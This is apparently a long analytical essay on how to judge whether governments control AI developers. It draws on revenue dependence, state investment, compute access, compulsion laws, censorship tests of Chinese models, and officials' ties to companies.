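The government's share of revenue is the obvious measure of dependence, but it is too high if the company could find other customers. A better estimate is

revenue lost = government's share of revenue × (1 − fraction the company could replace)

Suppose company A earns 40% of its revenue from ministries, which use the same software as banks. If the ministries stopped buying, A could replace nine-tenths of those sales within a year, so it would lose 4% of its revenue (0.40 × 0.10). Company B earns only 10% of its revenue from the government, but for a surveillance product that nobody else wants, so it would lose the full 10%. If B's costs are 92% of its revenue and it cannot cut them quickly, that loss would make it unprofitable. B is therefore more dependent on the government than A, although its government share is a quarter of A's.

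The terms of the contract also matter. A ministry that buys ten thousand subscriptions to a finished chatbot has some leverage over the seller but has not set its research goals. A contract to build a model that identifies military vehicles does set a research goal, but only for that project, and the company may have accepted it willingly.

Flexible contracts may give officials more say than contracts with fixed requirements, because officials can comment on every version of the product. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed and interviewed business leaders at AI firms about working for the Pentagon and found that they preferred flexible agreements, which let them develop a product in stages with the customer. Outsiders can sometimes obtain a written specification, but they will rarely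 see a record of officials' comments.

The conditions of a subsidy usually matter more than its amount. A tax break open to every company with a large laboratory, like the ones a US court inferred DJI was receiving, gives officials little leverage over any one company, while a grant that a city renews each year at its own discretion gives them much more.

### A numerical test: SF 328

American companies that want clearance for classified work must fill in Standard Form 328, or SF 328, which asks about foreign ownership, control and influence. It is one of the few official tests that puts a number on dependence. The May 2025 version, the Department of Defense's *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (2025), asks whether in its last fiscal year the company received

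- 5% or more of its revenue or net income from any single foreign person, a term that includes governments and companies
- 15% or more from all foreign persons together

The second threshold was 30% until the 2025 revision, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). The current February 2026 version, GSA's *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (2026), keeps both thresholds, according to Jones's *FOCI and the SF-328*. A company with 20% foreign revenue would have answered "no" before the 2025 revision and "yes" after it, without becoming any more dependent. The thresholds are therefore policy choices, not measured points at which a customer gains control, and a "yes" only starts a review.

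The form is about foreign influence, but the same questions apply to a company's own government. The two thresholds are useful for a company that sells to many public bodies. If twenty city police forces each supply 2% of its revenue, no single city reaches 5%, but together they supply 40%. Whether that 40% gives anyone leverage depends on whether a higher authority could make the cities act together. For an AI developer that loses money, only the revenue figure is meaningful, since it has no net income.

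Other parts of SF 328 are closer to a direct test of control. The company must disclose whether a foreign person has the power, "whether or not exercised", to direct any of its decisions. For some shareholdings, it must also report investors' attempts to influence its strategy or senior appointments, including attempts that failed. A failed attempt would be valuable evidence because it would show that the company had refused.

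### Chinese firms with police contracts

Researchers have measured the effect of government contracts most carefully in facial recognition. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) identified 7,837 Chinese facial recognition firms and searched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They found 28,023 contracts between these firms and public security agencies, mostly police forces. To measure innovation, they counted the software products each firm registered with the government and used a neural network to sort the products by intended customer.

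One study tested whether access to police data helps a firm, apart from the money and connections that come with any contract. It compared firms whose first police contract came from a place with many surveillance cameras per person with firms whose first contract came from a place with few, and measured the difference in how much each group's output changed after the contract. Over three years, the firms with access to more data released 1.9 more commercial products than the others, an increase of 20.2% on the level before the contract. They also released 2.9 more products for government use, an increase of 51.9%.

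About 60% of these 4.8 extra products were for governments. Before the firms' first contract, the share was less than half, counting only products that the researchers could classify as governmental or commercial. Police data therefore seems to have shifted the firms' work towards the state's needs, although their commercial work also grew. The size of the shift is uncertain because the neural network identified the intended customer correctly only about 72% of the time. The firms with data-rich contracts were also older and better funded, but the two groups' output had followed similar trends beforehand, so those advantages are less likely to explain the result.

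*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines whether repression itself encourages innovation. It combines the contract data with 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020. Police bought more facial recognition after unrest. Weather that usually encourages protest led to less unrest in places that already had more of the technology.

The researchers could not observe why a police force bought the software, so they inferred a political motive if the area had seen above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Two years after its first contract of this kind, a firm had released about ten more products, an increase of 48.6%, and had become three times as likely to start exporting. The 48.6% is not comparable with the earlier study's figures, which measured the extra effect of more data among firms that all had police contracts.

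The political contracts did not reduce commercial innovation compared with other police contracts, and Beraja and colleagues found no harm to firms without contracts. The Chinese state obtained technology for political control, and its suppliers obtained data, income and products they could sell elsewhere. This is good evidence that government buying can influence what AI firms develop. But the firms may well have wanted the work, so it is poor evidence that the state controls them.

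### State venture capital

The Chinese state also invests in AI firms. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) traced the holdings of 1,863 government funds through up to four layers of intermediate funds. From 2000 to 2023, these funds put $184 billion into 9,623 AI firms.

AI made up 23% of the government funds' investments and 21% of private funds' investments. One would expect a much larger gap if the state were using its funds to push money into AI against the market's judgment. Within AI, the government funds chose less proven firms. At the time of investment, the average firm backed by private funds had produced three times as much software as the average firm backed by government funds. The firms backed by government funds then grew faster in percentage terms, which was easier because they started from a lower base.

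When government and private funds backed the same firm, the government invested first about 71% of the time. Private investors were more likely to follow when a government fund had chosen the firm directly than when government money had reached it through another fund. They may have taken the government's choice as a sign that the firm would get official support. If so, the state can redirect private money without giving orders. The pattern could also arise because government funds are good at finding promising firms early.

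State money has since become even more common. *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) reports that state-affiliated investors supplied over 90% of the capital committed to China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021. *国资掌控七成股权资金 2026募投规模强势回暖* (中财网, 2026) reports that managers with state backing ran 71.1% of equity-fund money in the first half of 2026. This is a different measure, so the lower figure does not mean that the state's role has shrunk. *Stricter Rules, State Capital Are Rewiring China’s Venture Ecosystem* (Yue, 2026) links the dominance of state funds to stricter regulation, which is driving out weaker private funds.

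*DeepSeek and China's AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* (Lazarus, 2026) reports that government-linked investors took part in more than 140 AI deals in 2025, compared with fewer than ten a year before 2018. Foreign money has become harder to get. The United States began restricting its own investors in January 2025, and in April 2026 China's economic planners reportedly told Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance not to accept American capital without clearance. Developers still have some alternatives to state money. Liang put his own money into DeepSeek, and Zhipu and MiniMax sold shares in Hong Kong. But a start-up without a rich founder or access to the stock market may now find state money very hard to replace.

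### Incentives and commands

Dependence matters because it allows a government to turn an incentive into a command. An incentive makes the government's preferred project more profitable, but a company that declines it keeps what it already had, whereas refusing a command carries a penalty.

Suppose a developer's own research plan is worth $150 million to it, and the project the government prefers is worth $80 million. A $30 million subsidy raises the value of the government's project to $110 million, so the developer still chooses its own plan. Now suppose the government instead threatens to cancel existing contracts worth $90 million in profit. Refusing would then be worth a net $60 million to the developer, so it accepts the $80 million project. It would refuse if the threatened contracts were worth only $20 million.

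Chinese fund managers seem to expect state money to come with interference. For *Investing with the Government*, Colonnelli, Li and Liu (2023) asked 688 managers to each rate 20 fictional investors on a ten-point scale. The managers had a reason to answer honestly, because a data company had promised to use the ratings to introduce them to real investors. Government ties lowered an investor's rating by 0.114 points on average, which the researchers equate to giving up nearly $70 million in potential investment. The dislike was concentrated among private managers and strongest among the best performers. In follow-up surveys, the main complaint was political interference in investment decisions.

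The penalty is small, at a tenth of a point, and the result concerns fund managers rather than AI developers. Still, it suggests that state money differs from other money. It also suggests that companies with the best alternatives are the most likely to avoid state investors, so those that accept state money may be more dependent from the start.

### Developers in China, the United States and France

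SenseTime, one of China's best-known facial-recognition companies, earned about 46% of its 2021 revenue from its smart-city business, which sold mainly to local governments. According to its accounts, those sales fell from 2.1 billion yuan in 2021 to 1.1 billion in 2022. Total revenue fell by about 0.9 billion yuan, so SenseTime's other businesses replaced only about 15% of the lost sales that year. By this measure, the company was highly dependent on local governments. This gave them considerable leverage over SenseTime, but nothing indicates that they cut their spending to punish it. SenseTime has since shifted towards generative AI, and its dependence today may be very different.

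In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. When the Pentagon announced OpenAI's agreement, it committed only about $2 million. The table counts each full ceiling as spent within one year, which gives the highest possible dependence.

| Company | Approximate annual revenue, 2025 | Ceiling as a share of revenue |
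|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $13 billion | 1.5% |
| Anthropic | $5 billion (annual rate in August) | 4% |
| Google (whole Alphabet group) | $400 billion | 0.05% |
| xAI | $500 million (reported forecast, without the social network X) | 40% |

Only xAI would exceed SF 328's 5% threshold. xAI has since become part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which has large contracts with NASA and the Pentagon, so the relevant figure is now the whole group's dependence. The Pentagon agreements paid for prototypes for military and administrative use. They set goals for particular projects, but at these amounts they could hardly determine OpenAI's or Google's overall research. The contract ceiling can understate what a company stands to lose. The Pentagon's later break with Anthropic also put Anthropic's business with other customers at risk.

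The French public investment bank Bpifrance owns shares in Mistral, a Paris company that develops language models. Bpifrance took part in Mistral's €1.7 billion funding round in September 2025, but the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML supplied €1.3 billion of that total. In January 2026, the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that gives the forces and several public research bodies access to Mistral's models and services. A framework agreement sets the terms for future orders, so it does not show how much the ministry will spend. Without that figure, outsiders cannot calculate the ministry's share of Mistral's revenue.

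Mistral may depend on the French state in a way that its revenue does not show. It sells itself as a European alternative to American AI, and losing the state's support could put off other customers looking for such an alternative. This gives the government some influence, but there is no public evidence that it has overruled Mistral on research. The investment and the military agreement may both follow from France's wish for a national AI champion, so they may not be independent evidence of control.

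### Chips, electricity and export licences

Computing power is often harder to replace than a customer. Training a large model takes thousands of advanced chips working together, and few suppliers can provide them. The earlier formula also applies to computing power. A developer that gets 70% of its computing power from a city-subsidised data centre, and could replace half of that in time, would lose 35% of its computing power if it fell out with the city. Losing that much during a training run could be worse than losing 35% of its sales.

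*China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) describes how the Chinese state provides much of what developers need. The state plans power stations together with data centres, and since 2022 a national project has moved computing to western provinces with cheap land and electricity. The state also protects domestic chipmakers through procurement rules, tax breaks and informal guidance that state-linked data centres should move away from the American company Nvidia. Yu compares this to building a stage on which companies compete.

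If every developer can rent the same subsidised computing, using it is weak evidence that the state controls any one of them. It would be stronger evidence if officials decided, company by company, who got scarce chips. The guidance on Nvidia is different because it limits the choices of every developer that rents from a state-linked data centre. Such a developer may train on Huawei chips because the data centre has nothing else, even if it never receives an instruction itself. The guidance influences which hardware the developer uses but doesn't determine what it builds.

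Export licences can make a company dependent on a foreign government. In December 2023, the head of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, told the Financial Times that it was phasing out Chinese hardware to keep its access to American chips. The US government could refuse licences for chips that G42 could not get elsewhere, so it had power over the company without needing to own shares in it or buy its products. It has similar power over American companies' sales abroad. The temporary export controls on two of Anthropic's models in 2026 could have cost the company far more than its defence agreement was worth.

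Public records rarely show how officials allocate chips or why they delay a licence. The most useful evidence would be a dated record of a developer refusing a government request, losing computing power that its competitors kept, and regaining it after it complied.

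## Laws that compel companies, and tests of their effect on models

Even if a government owns no part of a company and buys nothing from it, a statute may let it demand the company's data, work or access to its systems. American officials often cite China's intelligence law as a reason to distrust Chinese AI developers. The United States, Russia and Britain also have laws that compel companies. The laws differ most in who must approve a demand and whether the company may talk about it.

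### The dispute over Article 7

China enacted its National Intelligence Law in June 2017. Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies seek that help. The Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* translates this as a power to "request" support, while China Justice Observer, a legal information site, uses "require". The difference is smaller than it looks because Article 28 allows the authorities to detain people for up to 15 days for obstructing intelligence work.

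Many foreign analysts read Article 7 as an open duty to obey. Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, criticised the law's "ill-defined and open-ended" obligations. The law does not define intelligence work, list the kinds of help an agency may demand, or require a judge's approval. It also gives companies no procedure for contesting a demand in court. NCSC (2023), the US government's counterintelligence centre, warned that China's security laws may also compel Chinese employees of American firms in China to assist intelligence work.

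On the rival reading, Article 7 is a general clause with limits. In 2018 two Chinese lawyers argued to American regulators on behalf of Huawei that no Chinese law lets the state order an equipment maker to install back doors. The text gives them some support. Article 14 covers only "necessary" help, and Article 8 requires the agencies to respect the lawful rights of organisations. Broad civic duties are also common in Chinese statutes. For example, all enterprises must "guard against and stop espionage" (China Daily, *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2023). On this reading, an agency that wants a company's source code needs a more specific legal power than Article 7.

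The two sides disagree more about who would enforce the limits than about the wording. Donald Clarke, an American specialist in Chinese law, responded to the Huawei opinion by arguing that legal limits mean little if no court will enforce them against a security agency. He is probably right, but that also makes Article 7 less important. If the state can compel help whatever the statute says, repealing the statute would not make Chinese companies much more independent.

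### China's rules for generative AI

China's rules on what AI models may write are more specific than Article 7, and there is better evidence of how the state uses them. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) summarises the Interim Measures, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 of the Measures requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. Under Article 17, a provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the CAC, the internet regulator, before release. Providers had registered 611 services by November 2025, according to CEIAS, a research institute in Slovakia.

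A technical standard from February 2024 requires developers to keep a bank of at least 500 questions that their model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample from it. The model may refuse no more than 5% of a second set of questions, which it should answer. The standard can therefore explain a high refusal rate on Chinese politics without a secret order.

The CAC has also reported, in an account quoted by Pan and Xu, that after a 2025 campaign against the abuse of AI, BaiChuan had tightened its data collection, and 360 and DeepInsight had become better at blocking politically sensitive content. This is good evidence that the state exercises its power over what models write. We can infer little from it about other research, and Article 2 exempts models not offered to the public in China.

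### American and Russian powers

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government obtain the messages of non-Americans abroad from American communications and cloud companies. A special court approves categories of surveillance once a year, but not each target. A company can ask that court to set aside an order. Goitein (2026) argues in *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, Explained* that the law has let the government evade privacy protections and spy on Americans.

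In 2024 Congress extended the duty to almost any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. This wider definition could well cover an AI company that stores users' conversations. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but the court had approved a one-year certification in March. Collection has therefore continued, and companies must still comply, as *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains.

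The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president, acting through government departments, require a company to fill federal orders before those of other customers and to hand over information about its business. President Trump used it in March 2020 to make General Motors produce ventilators. In 2023 the Biden administration used it to make AI developers report their largest training runs, a requirement that Trump revoked in January 2025. The Pentagon later threatened to use the act against Anthropic. A company can challenge an order in the ordinary courts, and the act does not generally forbid the company from discussing it.

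Russia's SORM system requires telecoms and internet companies to install equipment that lets the FSB, the security service, read traffic directly. Other rules make them store the content of messages for up to six months and keep Russians' personal data inside the country. The FSB needs a court order to read content but does not have to show it to the company, so the company may not know whose data the FSB has read. The European Court of Human Rights criticised this arrangement in 2015.

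### Britain's notice to Apple

A British technical capability notice orders a company to keep the ability to help with surveillance. This help can include removing encryption the company has applied. Under *Part 9 Miscellaneous and general provisions* of the Investigatory Powers Act, the home secretary must consult the company, judge the notice necessary and proportionate, and get approval from a Judicial Commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge. A company that asks for a review does not have to comply during the review, but it may not make changes that would weaken its ability to help.

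The same part of the act allows national security notices, which can make a telecoms operator "carry out any conduct" to assist an intelligence service. That wording is about as broad as Article 14 of the Chinese law. But a British notice needs a Judicial Commissioner's approval, and its main purpose cannot be something that requires a warrant.

Section 255 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* bars a company from disclosing, without the home secretary's permission, that it has received either kind of notice. In February 2025, after press reports of such a notice, Apple stopped offering British users a feature that encrypts their cloud data so that Apple itself cannot read it. The government refused to confirm that a notice existed. When Apple sued, the Home Office wanted even the existence of the case kept secret, according to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal judges who heard it (Carmichael,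 Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). Apple said Britain let it brief the US vice-president and attorney general but not Congress.

On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that the government "has given Apple a technical capability notice" (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). The tribunal has yet to decide whether the notice was lawful. The case shows that a government used a power over the product of a company in which it has no controlling stake, but not that Britain controls Apple in general. Apple apparently met the demand by withdrawing the feature in one country rather than weakening it everywhere.

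| Power | Who can order | Court review | May the company speak? | Documented use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: Articles 7 and 14 | Intelligence agencies | None required in advance | No | No public case naming an AI developer |
| China: generative AI rules | CAC | None required in advance | The rules are public | CAC named developers that changed their models in 2025 |
| US: Section 702 | Attorney general and director of national intelligence | Yearly approval; companies can challenge orders | Only in broad numerical ranges | 268,590 foreign targets in 2023 |
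| US: Defense Production Act | President and departments | Ordinary courts, afterwards | Generally yes | Ventilators, 2020; AI reporting, 2023 |
| Russia: SORM and storage rules | FSB and regulators | Court order, which the company need not see | No | Telegram fined in 2017 for withholding encryption keys |
| Britain: technical capability notice | Home secretary | Judicial Commissioner, then tribunal | Only with permission | Apple |

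### Why the statutes and the denials prove little

A law that binds every company in a country is evidence that the government can control a company, not that it has done so, as in *TikTok v. Garland*. How much power the law gives the government depends on what happens to a company that refuses. Apple could take its objection to a tribunal, which ruled against the government on secrecy, but a Chinese company has no comparable route under the intelligence law.

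How much the public knows about government demands on companies depends on how open the country is, as well as how often its government uses its powers. American and British demands are better known partly because those countries have disclosure rules, independent courts and a press that publishes leaks. The lack of public cases under Article 7 is therefore weak evidence that China rarely uses it.

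Secrecy clauses also make a company's denial weaker evidence. Suppose reporters ask companies whether they have received an order, and 95% of those without one deny it. If companies may speak freely, perhaps only 20% of those with an order would deny it. A denial then has a likelihood ratio of 0.21 (20% divided by 95%) and lowers a 20% chance of an order to 5%. If disclosure is illegal and 80% of companies with an order deny it, the ratio is 0.84 and the chance falls only to about 17%.

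Most secrecy clauses do not require a company to lie, because it can decline to comment. But a refusal to comment is evidence of an order only if companies without orders normally answer the question. Britain's policy of neither confirming nor denying notices prevents that inference, because the response is the same whether or not a notice exists. In Russia, a company could sincerely deny government access and still be wrong, because the FSB does not need its help to read the data.

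A company's actions can reveal more than its statements. Apple could not lawfully mention the notice, but anyone could see that it had withdrawn a security feature only in Britain.

### How Chinese models answer political questions

Outsiders can test political content by questioning the models. Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. The topics included protests, dissidents and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. Five versions of OpenAI's GPT and Meta's Llama refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. DeepSeek's answers were also completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese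 scientist.

The US government published its own tests in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic. The DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the US models, but that ratio can reflect low rates. DeepSeek V3.1 echoed misleading talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The evaluator was not disinterested, since the announcement quoted the commerce secretary as saying that American AI "dominates", but Pan and Xu's independent results support the same conclusion.

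A second government test, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, found that Moonshot's model agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. This test used more questions, so its percentages can't be compared with DeepSeek's earlier ones. By contrast, *Controlling information in the age of AI* found that three Chinese chatbots gave nearly identical answers in Mandarin, English, French and Japanese. These chatbots may have had extra filters that the models in the government tests lacked.

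These comparisons between companies have a common weakness. Chinese and American models differ in training data, size and general caution as well as in the laws their developers must follow. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, avoided much of this problem by comparing each model with itself. They asked ten models for help with lawful, peaceful political activities, such as organising a petition. Each request came in three versions that differed only in the names of the cities and the government. These are the refusal rates in English for the four main Chinese models and the four American ones:

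| Developers | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The task was the same each time, so general caution cannot explain the gap of 62 percentage points for the Chinese models. These models also refused 54% of requests to mobilise people in support of the government, compared with 24% of requests that only expressed support. But the American models also refused more often when the setting was China, so Chinese regulation cannot be the only cause of such a pattern.

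When Liu and colleagues repeated the test in Chinese, the gap between settings fell to about 20 points, partly because the models evaded more questions without openly refusing. Evasive answers made up 23% of the answers to political questions in Chinese and 2% in English, so a test that counts only refusals would miss much of the censorship.

### Rules, training data or a specific instruction

These results could arise because the developer is complying with the published content rules, because its model absorbed the state's views from its training data, or because an official gave the company a specific instruction. Only the last would be evidence that the state directs that company in particular.

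Compliance explains the refusals best. In Pan and Xu's study, the gap between Chinese and other models shrank on 30 less sensitive topics, which would be odd if the Chinese models were simply worse or more cautious. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was released before the 2023 rules took effect, although its academic origins may also explain why it refused less. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, found differences between Chinese models aimed at foreign users and those aimed at domestic ones. Rules that apply only to services offered in China could explain those differences, but so could ordinary marketing.

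*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek's written reasoning and final answers diverged most on politically sensitive prompts. When a model includes information in its reasoning but omits it from its answer, the omission points to later training or filtering rather than a gap in the data.

Training data has a separate effect. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found text matching Chinese state-coordinated media in 1.64% of the Chinese documents in a widely used training collection, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. They also trained a small version of Llama on 6,400 articles that the Chinese government had scripted. When asked in Chinese about China's leaders and institutions, the trained model gave a more favourable answer than the original almost 80% of the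 time.

Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* that two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, also favoured Beijing more when questioned in Chinese. The CAC does not regulate OpenAI or Anthropic, so a favourable tone is poor evidence that a developer is following Chinese rules. Refusals are better evidence, because non-Chinese models rarely refused Pan and Xu's questions.

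None of these studies tested whether developers had received a specific instruction. Refusing peaceful pro-government petitions goes beyond the published bans on subversion and separatism. This might reflect unpublished guidance, but a developer that faces much larger penalties for answering too much than for refusing too much would be overcautious even without it.

A model's refusals cannot show whether the state controls the company that made it. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, had very high refusal rates when asked in Russian about political figures. GigaChat comes from the state-controlled bank Sber, but YandexGPT comes from Yandex, which is privately owned. Some of the refusals may have occurred only because the model did not recognise the person.

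### A test that could separate the explanations

An experiment could separate the effects of data from those of company decisions by testing one model at three stages. Researchers would first test the base model, which the developer has not yet trained to answer or refuse questions, by having it complete sentences about known facts. They would then test the finished model on their own computers, and finally the developer's public service. If the base model omitted or distorted 8% of the facts, the finished model 35% and the service 50%, the training data would account for about 8 points, later training for 27 and the service's filters for 15.

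Each stage needs its own test because censorship can enter at any of them. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that DeepSeek R1's censorship carries over to models trained on its outputs, so some of it must be in the model itself. Filters can also act on words that have nothing to do with the question. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), all three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about a liquor company whose annual report quoted a speech by Xi Jinping. Chinese models gave such refusals in only 18 of 23,736 attempts. According to the paper, a model that never refused on another company's service might still refuse on its developer's own.

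Testing the three stages would not separate the effects of published rules from those of a specific instruction, because both act through the company's decisions. To distinguish them, researchers would need to follow several developers over time. They could ask each service the same questions every day, including some on narrow topics that the published rules do not cover, and record every new rule and model version. If one service stopped answering questions about a provincial bank, for example, while its competitors continued and no rule or version had changed, a specific instruction would become more likely. The company might also have acted on its own, perhaps after a complaint from the bank. If every service stopped on the same day, a common instruction from a regulator would be the better explanation, and the change would not show that any one developer was closer to the state than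 the others.

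## Officials, staff and travel controls

If an official did tell a developer to stop its model from answering questions about a provincial bank, someone had to pass on the instruction, so analysts look for people with ties to both the government and the company. Examples include a retired general on the board or a city official with a desk at headquarters. These ties are easy to find because companies announce appointments and executives publish their career histories, but they differ greatly in how much power they give a government. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

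| Tie | What it gives the government | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Former official hired by the company | Perhaps a sympathetic listener | Paul Nakasone at OpenAI, 2024 |
| Company staff serving part-time in government | Advice and personal contacts | US Army's Detachment 201, since 2025 |
| Official posted inside the company | Information about the company | Hangzhou, 2019 |
| One person holding both roles | A decision-maker on both sides | Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed at G42 |
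| Power to appoint or remove managers | Managers who depend on it for their jobs | General Motors, 2009 |
| Limits on where staff may travel or work | A hold over people the company needs | DeepSeek, reported in 2025 and 2026 |

This order assumes that the tie exists. The DeepSeek case would be among the most informative if confirmed, but it has the weakest sources.

### Former officials

Retired US Army general Paul Nakasone directed the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, until early 2024. On 13 June 2024 he joined OpenAI's board and its safety and security committee. OpenAI (2024) presented him as a leading expert in cybersecurity. Edward Snowden, who leaked NSA documents in 2013, responded, "Do not ever trust OpenAI or its products", as Roytburg (2024) reported in Fortune. Snowden saw only one possible reason to put a former NSA director on a board.

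At least one other reason could explain Nakasone's appointment. A company that stores valuable models and millions of private conversations needs protection from hackers, and few people know more about that than he does. The appointment makes sense under either explanation, so it can't show which is right. He had also left his government posts by then, according to ABC News' *OpenAI appoints former top US cyberwarrior Paul Nakasone to its board*, and he was one director among several. If 40% of state-controlled AI companies and 30% of comparable independent ones had a former security chief on the board, finding one would raise an initial estimate of the chance of state control from 20% to 25%.

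Former officials can matter more when they run the company. *Politically Connected CEOs, Corporate Governance, and Post-IPO Performance* (Fan, Wong and Zhang, 2007) examined 790 Chinese companies that the state had partly privatised. About 27% had a chief executive who was a current or former official. Over the three years after listing, the shares of those companies did almost 18% worse than those of the others. But the state often remained the controlling shareholder and could choose the chief executive, so the result may reflect that power more than the executives' earlier careers.

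*The Cost of Political Connections* (Bertrand, Kramarz and colleagues, 2018) used data on individual French plants to see where each company added jobs. Companies with politically connected chief executives created more jobs in closely contested areas, especially around elections. They were also less profitable, and the researchers found no extra subsidies or tax breaks that would have made up for it. This is good evidence that connections can change what a company does at its owners' expense. It does not show that a politician gave an order, since a chief executive may have been helping old friends.

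### What a shared background shows

In February 2025 The Wire China published a roster of 52 people leading Chinese AI. WireScreen later counted seven Communist Party members among them, and 12 people who worked at institutions on US government restriction lists. Only one person was in both groups.

That small overlap could suggest that Washington has restricted the wrong institutions, or that party members avoid the sensitive ones. It supports neither conclusion. If party membership and work at a restricted institution were unrelated, the expected overlap would be

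52 × (7 ÷ 52) × (12 ÷ 52) ≈ 1.6 people.

An overlap of one or none would then occur about 48% of the time.

The two groups are also poor measures of closeness to the state. The party members are officials, laboratory directors and one chief executive, and the roster includes four government policymakers, who would normally be party members because of their jobs. The number of people at restricted institutions depends on the date of the count. The United States added the Beijing Academy of AI to a restriction list in March 2025, and Alibaba and Baidu to the 1260H list in June 2026. If everyone kept the same job, those additions would raise the number from 12 to at least 17 without any change in anyone's relations with the Chinese government.

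Of the 52, 16 had worked at Microsoft, the largest shared background in the group. Most of them worked at its Beijing research laboratory, which opened in 1998. The 16 include the chief executives of StepFun and SenseTime and the head of the state-controlled Beijing Academy of AI. The laboratory trained many of the people who later ran the industry because it was one of the best places in China to do computer science. Nobody takes their time at Microsoft as evidence that the company directs Chinese AI.

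The same caution applies to a shared university or ministry. Two people picked at random from the roster have a 9% chance of both having worked at Microsoft, and an analyst who also checks universities, home towns and advisory committees will find links between many pairs. A shared past can help explain how a message might have travelled, but it is weak evidence that anyone sent one.

### Executives in uniform

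On 13 June 2025 the US Army swore four technology executives into a new reserve unit, Detachment 201, as part-time senior advisers. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, who had left OpenAI the previous November. All four became lieutenant colonels, according to MeriTalk, a site that covers government technology. The US Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025) describes the unit's purpose as combining commercial technology with military innovation. Three more executives joined on 10 June 2026, including Cloudflare's chief technology officer.

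Unlike Nakasone at OpenAI, these officers have a current duty to the government, but that duty covers their work for the Army. The U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026) reports that the first group advised on munitions supply chains, investment in the Army's own factories, and strategies for autonomous systems and counter-drone technology. None of this work gave the Army a say in which models OpenAI or Meta trained.

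The companies could easily be influencing the Army instead. Palantir sells software to the Army, so an executive who advises generals on technology may shape what they buy. Detachment 201 is therefore better evidence of access than of control. It would be stronger evidence of control if an executive had changed their own company's product after a superior officer requested it.

### Officials posted inside companies

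In September 2019 the Chinese city of Hangzhou said it would send officials to 100 local companies, including Alibaba and the carmaker Geely. The officials would serve for a year under the city government's supervision, according to CNN's *China is sending government officials into companies like Alibaba and Geely* (2019). The provincial government said they would help companies deal with the authorities and would not interfere in business decisions. Alibaba said the same about its own representative.

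The South China Morning Post's *China assigns officials to 100 companies in nation’s cradle of private enterprises* called the plan a "charm offensive" and also reported that the officials would have no control. Alibaba owned the newspaper at the time, so this is not fully independent confirmation. The officials could still have learned a good deal about the companies and passed it to the city, their employer.

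The list of companies that were sent representatives is more useful than the promises. A document that a local industry official posted online named both Hikvision, a surveillance-camera maker whose controlling shareholder is a state-owned defence electronics group, and private companies such as NetEase. If the city sent representatives to both kinds of company, having one is weak evidence that the state controls a company.

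### One person in both roles

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, a brother of the president of the United Arab Emirates, became the country's national security adviser in 2016 (UAE Cabinet, *President names Tahnoun bin Zayed as National Security Advisor*). He chairs the AI company G42, according to IHC, an Abu Dhabi conglomerate that he also chairs. He was still national security adviser in October 2026 (The National, *Sheikh Tahnoon holds talks with US venture capitalist David Fialkow*, 2026).

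Sheikh Tahnoon's other posts make the overlap larger. Outlook India's *Who Is Sheikh Tahnoon Bin Zayed?* lists him as chairman of Abu Dhabi's biggest sovereign wealth fund, the emirate's AI policy council and MGX, a fund that has invested in OpenAI. A Chinese manager who is also a company's party secretary holds two roles as well, but has far less authority over the state's money and security policy.

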